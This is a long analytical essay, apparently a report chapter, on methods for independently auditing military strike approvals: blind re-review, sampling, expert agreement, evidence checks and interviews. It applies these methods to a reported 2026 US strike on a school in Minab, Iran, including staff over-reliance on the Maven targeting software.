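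For *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues gave 191 Dutch doctors the same accounts of emergency care with different endings. In a case of abdominal pain, 88 percent of the doctors rated the care adequate if the patient did well, 84 percent if the account gave no ending, and 44 percent if the patient did badly. In a chest pain case that the researchers had chosen as an example of poor care, 24 percent rated the care adequate if the patient did well, compared with 8 percent if the account gave no ending. Reviewers who know that a strike killed the right man can therefore mistake a careless approval for a sound one.

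Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result. Hindsight bias means believing that the result was easier to foresee than it was. Doctors who knew that an abdominal pain case had ended badly put the chance of a bad ending at 32 percent, while those who did not know put it at 15 percent. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found in ten experiments with 2,043 people that harmful outcomes made people think harm had been more probable and therefore assign more blame. The test under the law of war is what a reasonable commander could have expected, so a reviewer who knows how many people died will struggle to apply it fairly.

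Expertise does not reliably stop reviewers from judging a decision by its outcome. In a Dutch study, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors' diagnostic decisions out of 10, with 6 as the pass mark. The same decisions earned an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The supervisors' years of clinical experience made no difference to this effect. They then wrote feedback and marked the trainees again, but the extra reflection did not change the scores.

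*Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) reports the same bias in judgments of military attacks. *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes the experiment, in which participants read about hypothetical attacks where civilians either died or did not. Most were more inclined to call an attack unlawful if civilians had died. Israeli students with field combat experience were the least affected, and Australian officers also did fairly well. Broude and Levy suggest that people who have made operational decisions may be less prone to the bias than legal experts. A panel should therefore include both lawyers and people who have approved strikes, preferably in another command. Because every group showed some bias, the panel still should not be told the outcomes.

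### Drawing and weighting the sample

Suppose a command approved 6,000 nominations in three months. The reviewer, not the command, draws 300 of them at random, and the experts conclude that 12 were unsupported, meaning that on the evidence in the package they would have refused the strike or asked for more evidence. That is 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.3 to 6.9 percent. Across all 6,000 approvals, the best estimate is 240 unsupported, with a plausible range of roughly 140 to 410. The width of the interval depends mainly on the sample size, so finding 12 unsupported approvals in a sample of 300 from 60,000 would give almost the same interval.

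An unsupported approval does not necessarily mean a strike on civilians, because the building may have been a missile store even though nothing in the package showed it.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has used this kind of sampling on insurers' decisions. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it drew a random sample of 250 refusals to authorise treatment and 250 refusals to pay, all from one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. They found that 13 percent of the refused treatments met Medicare's coverage rules. Because the sample was random, the inspectors could estimate that 1,631 of the nearly 12,300 such refusals that week met the rules, as the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth,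 Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* explains.

Some of that 13 percent reflected a dispute about the rules. Insurers had applied their own medical criteria, and federal guidance was too vague to show whether this was allowed. To avoid the same problem, a reviewer of strikes should give the experts the rules of engagement and the definition of positive identification that applied at the time. The health inspectors' review was also not blind to the original decision, because every case in the sample was a refusal.

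A random sample contains few of the approvals that worry a reviewer most. If approvers decided 600 of the 6,000 nominations in under a minute, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of those. If three of the 30 are unsupported approvals, that is consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 26 percent among fast approvals. The reviewer can get a much better estimate for that group by adding 120 more fast approvals, also drawn at random.

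| Time taken | Approvals | Re-decided | Unsupported | Approvals each case represents | Estimated total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 600 | 150 | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| A minute or more | 5,400 | 270 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| All | 6,000 | 420 | 27 | | 252 |

Dividing 27 by 420 gives 6.4 percent, which overstates the share of unsupported approvals because the reviewer deliberately oversampled fast approvals. Weighting corrects for this by counting each re-decided case once for every approval it represents. The weighted estimate is 252 of 6,000 approvals, or 4.2 percent. In the enlarged sample, 12 percent of the fast approvals were unsupported, compared with 3.3 percent of the others, which suggests that hurrying led to worse decisions.

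The reviewer should also include cases from surges and from strikes with high expected civilian harm. A fast approval during a surge belongs to two of these groups, so the reviewer has to divide the approvals into non-overlapping groups or weight each case by its overall chance of selection.

Experts should re-decide refused nominations too, because if they see only approvals, they know the original decision every time. Re-deciding refusals also helps estimate the share of unsupported nominations that approvers catch, which can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone. Suppose the command refused 200 nominations over doubts about the evidence, and the experts re-decide 50 of them and also refuse 30. That suggests about 120 of the 200 refusals were justified. If approvers let another 240 unsupported nominations through, they caught a third of the total. If they let through between 140 and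 410, they caught between 23 and 46 percent. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimate of justified refusals.

### Rebuilding the package

Someone who will not serve on the panel uses the locked copy or the edit history to reconstruct each package as it stood at the moment of approval. That person removes the decision, the approver's name, the damage assessment and anything else that arrived later. File names and folder labels can also reveal the outcome, for example when a package is stored in a folder of civilian harm investigations.

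After deciding each case, the experts should say whether they recognised it. If one did, the reviewer gives the case to another expert. Nobody can hide the outcome of a widely reported strike, so a fresh decision on it deserves less weight than one on an obscure strike.

Experts with unlimited time can establish what the evidence supported, but the approver may have had four minutes before a truck disappeared. For urgent targets, the reviewer can give a second group of experts only as much time as the approver had. If this group approves a nomination that the first group refuses, the approver may have done all that was feasible.

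### When experts disagree

Experts who read the same file often reach different conclusions. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) analysed ratings by trained doctors who judged from the notes of patients who had died whether better care could have saved them. Differences between the cases accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the British ratings and 23 percent in the American ones. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from inconsistent judgments. To judge a single death reliably, a hospital would need to average about 12 independent reviews. Estimating the rate of preventable deaths across a hospital system takes far fewer reviews per case, because averaging over many cases reduces the noise.

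Averaging does not remove all of the error when the thing being counted is rare. In the British data, reviewers called a death probably or definitely preventable in 9 percent of ratings. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues corrected for the reviewers' inconsistency, fewer than 1 percent of deaths met that standard. A re-review of strikes could overstate the number of unsupported approvals in the same way. Suppose six of 300 approvals are unsupported, and an expert recognises all six but also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the sound ones. The expert will reject about 12 approvals, half of them wrongly.

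For this reason, two experts should decide each case separately. Suppose that each refuses 12 of the 300 cases, but they both refuse only six of the same ones. They agree on 288 cases, or 96 percent. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two people who each refused 12 cases at random would agree about 92 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.48 here, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

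*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains that kappa can be low when a finding is rare, even if raw agreement is high. Gwet's AC1, an alternative, is less sensitive to rarity and gives 0.96 for the same 300 decisions. Because a command and its critics could each quote the figure that suits them, the reviewer should publish the underlying counts. In this case, 18 packages were refused by at least one expert, including six refused by both.

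A third expert can then decide the 12 disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers. If the third expert refuses six of them, the total is 12 unsupported approvals, the 4 percent in the example. The reviewer should also report that the count could have ranged from six to 18, or 2 to 6 percent, depending on the third expert's decisions. This uncertainty is in addition to the sampling error. Having the first two experts discuss the disputed cases instead may only make them look more consistent. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite a study from 2000 which found that discussion between reviewers did not improve the reliability of hospital reviews.

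Experts with the right clearances will be scarce. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for reviewing 4,000 English hospital records, offers a design that needs less of reviewers' time. It assigns the records to 80 reviewers at random and has a second person review only 800 records, enough to measure agreement between reviewers. A review of strikes would also need a second opinion on every refusal, because mistaken refusals can badly distort a low rate.

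Judgments about how many civilian deaths are excessive need even more caution. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and others, tested legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academics and 234 American and Israeli officers considered two wartime scenarios and disagreed on how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Israeli officers tolerated fewer than American officers did. Unlike laypeople, though, the experts and officers responded well to the factors that should matter.

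The experts should therefore answer separate questions about what the target was, who was likely to be nearby, and whether the expected harm was excessive. Two experts can reasonably settle whether a package contained evidence that a building was a barracks, but if they think eight expected deaths were too many, other equally qualified people might disagree. A reviewer should therefore call the expected harm excessive only if a larger panel almost unanimously does so. Reviewers can make the weaker finding that the approver never considered the harm without agreeing on how many expected deaths are too many.

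### Checking the package against other evidence

Experts who receive a package with false information will probably make the same mistake as the approver, as they would have with the Belgrade embassy. The reviewer therefore has to check the facts in the package as well as the decision.

The main precedent comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears only the government's side and relies on the FBI to get the facts right. Under the Woods Procedures, adopted in 2001, an FBI agent must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor must sign to confirm that the file is complete. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found serious errors in four applications for surveillance of one American. The office then audited other applications to see whether that case was unusual.

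The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700. DOJ OIG's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) reported that the FBI could not find the original files for four of them, and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. In each of the other 25 applications, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted, did not clearly support or did not cover. These applications averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

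The auditors compared each application only with its own file. They did not search for facts that the agent had left out or judge whether an error mattered. FBI lawyers then checked all 29 applications against the bureau's wider records. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the applications. Another 209 statements lacked proper support in the file, but the FBI found supporting documents elsewhere.

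Before counting an approval as unsupported, the reviewer should ask the command to produce any other evidence that existed at the time and to show that the approver had it. The approver may have learned something in a briefing that was never added to the package.

The department classed four of the 209 errors as material, meaning capable of influencing the court, and concluded that none had undermined the court's decisions. In one of the four, a target had expressed support for an organisation, and the application left out evidence that the target had said this to provoke law enforcement. Some of the errors classed as immaterial also look serious. For example, one application described a target as returning from a country of counterintelligence concern, while the file named a country on a different continent.

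The FBI publicly emphasised how few of the errors were material. In June 2020 it said that the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it had flagged 64 as errors and judged one to be material. That means errors in 2.4 percent of the statements, but also an average of more than four per application. A month later, the FBI said that the immaterial errors included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. DOJ OIG replied that 124 of the 201 errors known by then were not typing or date errors. One field office complained that the effort was going into "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of the facts that mattered.

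The field office had a point, since a missing photocopy does not make a statement false. But FBI field staff were poor judges of their own errors. In 30 instances they said something was not an error, and the department's lawyers later decided it was. They dismissed one omission as "subjective" before the lawyers found it material. The department had also conceded that at least two of the four applications from the 2019 case lacked enough evidence to justify surveillance.

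A reviewer can use an independent panel of experts to test whether an error mattered to a strike approval. The reviewer gives half of the experts the original package and the other half a corrected version. If both groups approve at the same rate, the error probably did not matter to this decision, though it may still point to a weakness that will matter in another.

The audit had gaps that a reviewer of strikes should avoid. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment, so they could not project the results to the 3,399 applications the FBI had listed for those five years. Finding faults in all 29 of a random sample would have supported a claim that at least 90 percent of applications had some fault. Earlier internal reviews had a different weakness. Field offices knew in advance which application the reviewers would examine and had time to collect documents. The reviewers still found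 about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, but classed none as material.

Errors also carried over from one application to the next. Some agents told the auditors that they checked only new facts when they renewed an application, because they had verified the rest the first time. A target folder that staff update for years poses the same risk, so the reviewer should check its oldest facts as carefully as its newest.

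No part of the audit compared the FBI's records with evidence from outside the FBI, but a review of strikes needs that comparison. Suppose the experts would again approve 288 of the 300 strikes. The reviewer takes 100 of those at random and checks what each building was, using commercial satellite images, local maps, school and clinic registers, and accounts from people who lived nearby. If three of the 100 buildings were not what the package described, the same is probably true of about nine of the 288. Adding those nine to the 12 unsupported approvals gives about 21 of 300, or about 7 percent.

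The two groups need different remedies. In the first group, the approver accepted a weak package. In the second, the package was convincing but wrong, and the reviewer has to ask whether anyone could have found the outside evidence before the strike. A satellite image that a company published a year before the strike was available in time, but a resident's testimony from the month after it was not.

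### Reading the stated reasons

The FBI supervisors who approved the Woods files generally left only a signature, so the auditors could not assess how thoroughly they had checked the files. If people who approve strikes have to write down their reasons, reviewers have more to examine.

Counting repeated text is a good start. If 4,100 of 6,000 approvals carry one of the same five sentences, approvers did not write those reasons for the individual cases. They may still have considered each case, especially if the software only let them choose from those five sentences. To find near-copies, the reviewer can remove names, dates and coordinates before comparing the texts.

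Van Sassen and colleagues provide a method for coding the remaining reasons. They divided each supervisor's comments into single ideas and labelled each idea as specific or generic ("good job" was generic). Two people independently coded some of the comments to check that their labels agreed. In critical comments, 88 percent of the ideas were specific, compared with 44 percent in favourable ones. People apparently explain objections in more detail than praise. A reviewer should therefore expect reasons for approving to be vaguer than reasons for refusing, and compare approvers with each other rather than their approvals with their refusals.

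A matching test measures how much an approver's reason depends on the particular case. Readers receive one reason and five packages of the same type, then guess which package the reason was given for. Random guesses would be right 20 percent of the time. If readers are right 25 percent of the time over 200 attempts, the reasons contain almost nothing about the particular targets.

Specific wording is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can write a different, detailed reason for every package. The reviewer should compare each reason with the software's summary and the log of opened files. An approver who cites drone video without having opened it, or seen it in a briefing, did not rely on that video. The reviewer should also look for mistakes repeated from the summary. If a building has three storeys in both the summary and the approver's reason but two in the image,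 the approver probably took the description from the summary.

### Questioning approvers

Interviews can reveal things that were never written down, such as a remark in a briefing or a commander's known impatience. They are much less reliable for establishing why someone made a decision. In an experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

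People can even explain decisions they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the rejected photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice with details found only in the face they had turned down. An officer who approved 80 nominations in a shift may explain them no more reliably than the volunteers did, though one who spent an hour on a single difficult strike will probably remember the real reasons better.

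Memory also shifts once people know what happened. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher estimates than they actually had for events they believed had taken place. An approver who learns that a strike killed a family may sincerely remember doubts they didn't have at the time.

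Interviewers are vulnerable too. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a paper on medical training, warns that people who run the same scenario repeatedly find it harder to recall how it looked the first time. An investigator who has spent six months on one strike has a similar problem. It would help if the first interviewer did not know the outcome and asked about several strikes, including some that went well. The approver would then not know which strike prompted the interview, unless it was already notorious.

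The approver should first describe the decision freely, then estimate how long it took and say which files were open, and only then see the logs. If the approver remembers spending ten minutes with the imagery but the log shows 40 seconds, the interviewer should ask for an explanation and record it separately from the first account. A mismatch doesn't prove that the approver lied, since they may have used a printed copy or a colleague's screen. People can also agree on something false, as the *Vincennes* crew did when they remembered the same wrong altitude, so approvers should give their accounts separately, before they have discussed the case.

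The most useful question to ask an approver is what would have made them refuse. The answer is hypothetical, but the reviewer can test it against the approver's past decisions. Suppose an approver says that imagery more than a year old would have made them refuse. The reviewer finds 40 packages with imagery that old, 38 of which the approver accepted. Either other evidence made up for the old imagery in those 38, which the experts can check, or the approver did not apply the rule.

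An interview in the 2019 surveillance case produced an answer of this kind that investigators could only partly check. The application had overstated the reliability of an informant, Christopher Steele. The FBI agent who handled Steele told the inspector general that he would not have approved the description if anyone had shown it to him, as the Woods Procedures required. The case was a scandal by then, so hindsight may have influenced his answer. But he was also saying that nobody had shown him the text, which investigators could check against the file.

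Junior staff need interviews away from their commanders and protection from reprisals. The reviewer should ask them when someone last stopped a strike, whom that person called and what happened next, and then look for the call in the records. Asking "Could you have stopped the strike?" is likely to get the official answer. If every supervisor says that any analyst can halt a strike, but only three of 20 analysts can explain how, the authority exists mainly on paper. If nobody has halted a strike in 6,000 approvals, the reviewer should ask the analysts about doubts they kept to themselves.

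## Applying the tests to the 2026 school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but has not published the result. Outsiders have learned a good deal about how the school got onto a target list, but almost nothing about who approved the strike or how that person decided.

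### What happened and who says so

US officials have said little on the record. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" it with an American missile. Most of the detail comes from *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke anonymously. They said they were not free to share everything, and outsiders cannot yet compare their account with the inquiry's report.

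The time and place are better established. According to Amnesty International (2026), US officials said the bombing of Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. A satellite image taken about 15 minutes before the time the governor gave shows no damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). UN investigators concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building. They ruled out both an errant missile and collateral damage from the attack on the military base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If they are right, the mistake was in identifying the building.

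Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. According to Shalev, Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, though these add up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168, a figure UN human rights experts used as a minimum in a July letter to Israel (OHCHR, 2026). Reports from the first weeks range from at least 165, which ProPublica attributes to Iranian health officials, to at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Sources that count the children separately give about 120 or 123, so they seem to disagree mostly about the number of adults.

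### How the school stayed classified as a base

The classification had once been correct. The school stood on land belonging to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the building was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago. The UN investigators say the school had operated since 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that the dividing walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

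Some American analysts noticed the changes, and in 2019 one of them logged remarks about them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. As with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, someone in the government had better information than the people choosing targets. Nobody has published the analyst's remarks, so it is unclear whether they mentioned a school, which would have been a reason to remove the target, or only changes such as a new wall and gate, which would have been a reason to look again.

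In late February 2026, Central Command was looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing a target list, which includes assessing how each target serves the objectives, used to take staff hours. According to the officials, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

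The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams could have rechecked the target. They map the civilians around a target, assess who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by roughly 90 percent to fewer than 20 people in total. The inspector general's May report on civilian harm also found heavy losses of staff. Central Command's team went from 10 people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed this partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never compulsory, though they had become routine.

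### What staff expected of Maven

The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on a target. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

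Palantir and the officials may both be right, Palantir about its contract and the officials about what users believed. Users who think the software checks the age of the evidence have a reason not to check it themselves, so a false belief about Maven could have contributed to the strike even if Maven worked as designed. The accounts describe software that accepted an old entry and passed it on in a list of recommendations. None of them describes Maven's image recognition mistaking the school for a base. It is not publicly known whether a language model handled the Minab nomination. In March, Central Command declined to discuss AI, citing the investigation.

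After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying facts and for errors that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such automated checks were feasible, though not that Palantir had promised them earlier. There are no public figures on how many errors the feature catches or misses, or how often it raises false alarms.

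### The five criteria

| Criterion | What is publicly known | Record that would settle it | Would more time with the same file have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The targeting data was outdated, and the 2019 remarks were in another system | The target package at approval, with the date of every image | Only if the file held an image that showed the changes |
| Time | Staff prepared much of the list in minutes; the approver's own review time is unknown | Timestamps, briefing schedules and the duty roster | Not if every image predated the school |
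| Competence | Some staff misunderstood what Maven checked; whether the approver did is unknown | Training material, user guidance and interviews | Perhaps, if the approver knew to ask how old the evidence was |
| Authority to refuse | Nothing public suggests that the approver lacked it | Refusals from the same target list, and what followed them | No, unless someone had a doubt to act on |
| Sensitivity to the evidence | Unknown | The approver's decisions on stronger and weaker packages | Unknown until experts decide the same file again |

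The approval most clearly fails on the information criterion. An analyst had raised a doubt in 2019, but the package did not include those remarks unless somebody copied them from the other system. If nobody did, the approval would fall short of the standard even if the approver had spent an hour on it.

How much the approver is to blame depends largely on the date of the newest image in the package. An image that still showed an undivided military compound would have been about nine years old. A later one would have shown the new walls, and from 2018 probably the soccer pitch as well. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, lists outdated imagery among the causes that Pentagon investigators found, which suggests the image was old. Even a careful approver could not have seen a school in such an image. The only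 clue would have been its date, and acting on that clue would have meant requesting newer imagery that was not in the package.

If the package did hold a recent image, that reflects much worse on the people who handled it, because somebody had to choose where the missiles would hit and would probably have looked at a picture of the building to do so.

### Running the tests

Tracing each fact to its origin would have exposed this error most directly. The strike's lawfulness depended on the claim that the Guard was using the building. Outsiders have already shown that commercial images, school signs and the murals on the outside walls contradict that claim. A reviewer still needs to find the last person who checked it against anything except the database. That requires the edit history of the database entry, the no-strike list as it stood that morning, and any request for vetting by the national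 intelligence agencies. More time with the same file would not have helped, because this test requires checking sources outside the file.

The reviewer should also ask whether staff ever treated the school as a separate target. The Public's Radio reports that satellite images suggest precision munitions also hit other buildings, including a clinic inside the complex. If one old entry covered the entire compound, confirming that the Guard still had a base there would have seemed to confirm the school as a target too.

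The workload test is hard to apply because the number of approvers is not public, but it is possible to estimate how long a basic check would have taken. Spending 15 minutes comparing each of the first day's 1,000 targets with the latest available image would have taken 250 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could have finished in two and a half days, while one person working the same hours would have needed 25 days. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, so it could no longer have done this check in the last days of February.

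A proper review of the civilians around each site would take much longer than 15 minutes, though not every target would need one. Staff could have started with fixed buildings whose newest image was more than a year old. Bloomberg's reporters considered it unclear whether the team would have questioned the Minab target during its usual checks. That caution is reasonable if the team worked from the same database, but with a recent image or a local map, the team would have had a good chance of spotting a school that operated openly.

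Haste is also a weaker excuse here than in most of the earlier cases. The Minab site was on a list of recommended targets before the campaign began, and it was a building, so it would still have been there the next day. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike had shortened the time for finalising targets. The demand had a military reason, since only the first strike could surprise the enemy, but leaving one doubtful building out of 1,000 targets would have done little to reduce that advantage.

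The refusal records for the first-day target list would show whether Minab passed a working check or whether there was hardly any check at all. If approvers sent back 60 of 1,100 nominations because the evidence looked old or thin, they were responding to at least some evidence. If they sent back none, the approvals of the other targets are suspect too. More time would have changed the approver's decision on Minab only if something in the file gave a reason to refuse.

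One acknowledged error among 1,000 targets would be a rate of 0.1 percent, but that is a minimum. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) reports that Cooper told Senator Kirsten Gillibrand the military was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties outside Minab and had no "indications" of any. Iranian opposition media had documented 1,701 civilian deaths in the war by then. Those deaths do not all imply wrongly nominated targets, since a lawful strike on a real base can kill civilians nearby. But without investigating the other strikes, the military cannot know how many involved the same kind of error as Minab.

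There seems to be no public test of whether Central Command's approvers catch planted errors. The reviewer would want one that uses former military buildings that have become schools, clinics or homes. Approvers would recognise Minab, so the testers should use other sites. Half of the target packages would include a recent image of the building. For the other half, the image would be in an archive that approvers can open but that the package does not mention. More time should help approvers catch the errors in the first group, but it will help with the second only if they use it to search the archive.

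The same test could measure Palantir's new feature. Suppose testers prepare 40 converted buildings. For 20 of them, Maven holds data showing the conversion, and for the other 20, that evidence is only in an unconnected system. If the feature flags 18 of the first 20 and none of the others, it would have flagged the Minab school only if Maven held a recent image of it. Testers should also measure how many of the unflagged buildings approvers catch with the feature on and off, because staff may look less closely when no warning appears. Some staff expected warnings even when Maven did not provide them, and they now have some reason to.

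Interviews should begin with the staff who expected Maven to flag stale data. The reviewer should ask whether that expectation came from a trainer, a colleague, a slide or their own experience, and whether they checked less because of it. Palantir employees with security clearances, some of them former senior military officials, keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, and they may remember what users were told. Before seeing the file again, the approver should say what would have made them refuse the strike. If they say they would have refused over a nine-year-old image, the reviewer can check what they did with other first-day packages that had images that old.

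### Bad data, hurry or reliance on AI

Bloomberg's sources blame all three causes. The reviewer can use blind re-review to separate them. Any expert would probably recognise the Minab package, so they should decide other packages from the first-day list that relied on equally old data. Each group of experts gets the packages with one thing changed, except for a comparison group, which gets them exactly as the approver did.

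| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Add the current image and any doubts recorded in other systems | Experts refuse packages that the comparison group approves |
| Hurried approval | Remove the time limit | Experts refuse more of the packages although the evidence is the same |
| Reliance on AI | Hide Maven's recommendation, or explain that it does not check the age of the data | Experts refuse more of the packages in the same time |

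More than one change may increase refusals, because the causes can work together. An approver in a hurry has more reason to trust software, and stale data is most dangerous when everyone assumes that someone else or the software has checked it. The experts would also know they were in a review, so they might be more careful in every group.

Bad data is the explanation with the strongest support in the public evidence. The building would probably not have been nominated as a target if the database had listed it as a school. The false entry predates both the rush in February and the Pentagon's rapid expansion of Maven over the previous year, so neither created it. But a stale entry does harm only when someone acts on it, and the approval process exists partly to catch such entries.

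The evidence of haste concerns the staff, and there is no public evidence of how long the final approver took. Condensing hours of work into minutes left the staff less time to notice anything odd. But part of that work was matching targets to objectives, and it is not known whether anyone doing it used to look at the buildings.

Officials who saw the inquiry from the inside attribute the error to reliance on AI, and they describe a specific mistaken belief about Maven. But they work for the institution that made the error, and it may be convenient for them to blame a contractor's product, just as it is convenient for Palantir to blame the data. Evidence that someone skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it would settle the question. Without that evidence, the false belief may have been common in the command and still not have affected this strike.

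The date of the newest image in the package would show the reviewer which explanation to pursue. If the package held only old images, bad data alone would be enough to explain why someone reading it approved the strike, while hurry and trust in Maven would help explain why nobody looked for a newer image. If it held a recent image, hurry and reliance on AI would be much more important in explaining the approval.

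### What outside review has achieved

In September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission pointed to murals, signs and playgrounds that had identified the school before the attack. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission as writing that Washington's failure to update its databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that the US had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

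The mission reached these findings without access to Iran or to American records. Its chair, Sara Hossain, said in a statement published in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that it had interviewed 73 witnesses and used satellite images, video and expert advice. The interviews were for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protests. Shalev writes that the mission contacted Washington three times and got no reply.

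The finding on verification is well supported because reaching it requires little inside information. If anyone with a commercial satellite image could see a school, a force that planned the strike in advance could have identified it too. Human Rights Watch (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the first leaks in March, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

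Recklessness is harder to establish from outside, because it depends on what people knew. The analyst who wrote the 2019 remarks knew that the site had changed, but that does not show that anyone who planned or approved the strike knew. The mission also relied on public statements by American leaders that played down civilian protection. The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth made his best-known remark, "No stupid rules of engagement", at a press conference on 2 March, two days after the strike. The remark is therefore evidence of an attitude, not of what the approver had been told. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The target package and the approver's messages would be the best evidence of what the planners and approver knew.

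The White House and the State Department dismissed the report by attacking the Human Rights Council, without answering the factual findings. It is hard to accuse the mission of siding with Tehran, since it also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The school's location raises a better objection. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that the inquiry may find that Iran failed to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians. Even if Iran did fail, the attacker would still have had to verify the target.

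The Pentagon apparently never carried out one independent check, the third phase of its damage assessment. CNN reported in July that the military had finished the first two phases within a week, confirming that the US was responsible. The third phase, which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out, would have examined all available information to identify what led to the strike. The Pentagon had not authorised it, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of the CNN report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A source told CNN that Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into the strike and that there had been no detailed analysis.

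That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's sources, who described a detailed inquiry. CNN's source most likely meant the damage assessment. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* notes that the separate investigation that began in March interviewed service members involved in the strike. But Cooper ordered that investigation into his own command, so the missing phase would have brought in analysts from outside that command.

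The investigation was in its final stages by June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. For months, officials described the report as nearly complete, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The elections were on 3 November, and by early December the report still did not seem to be public.

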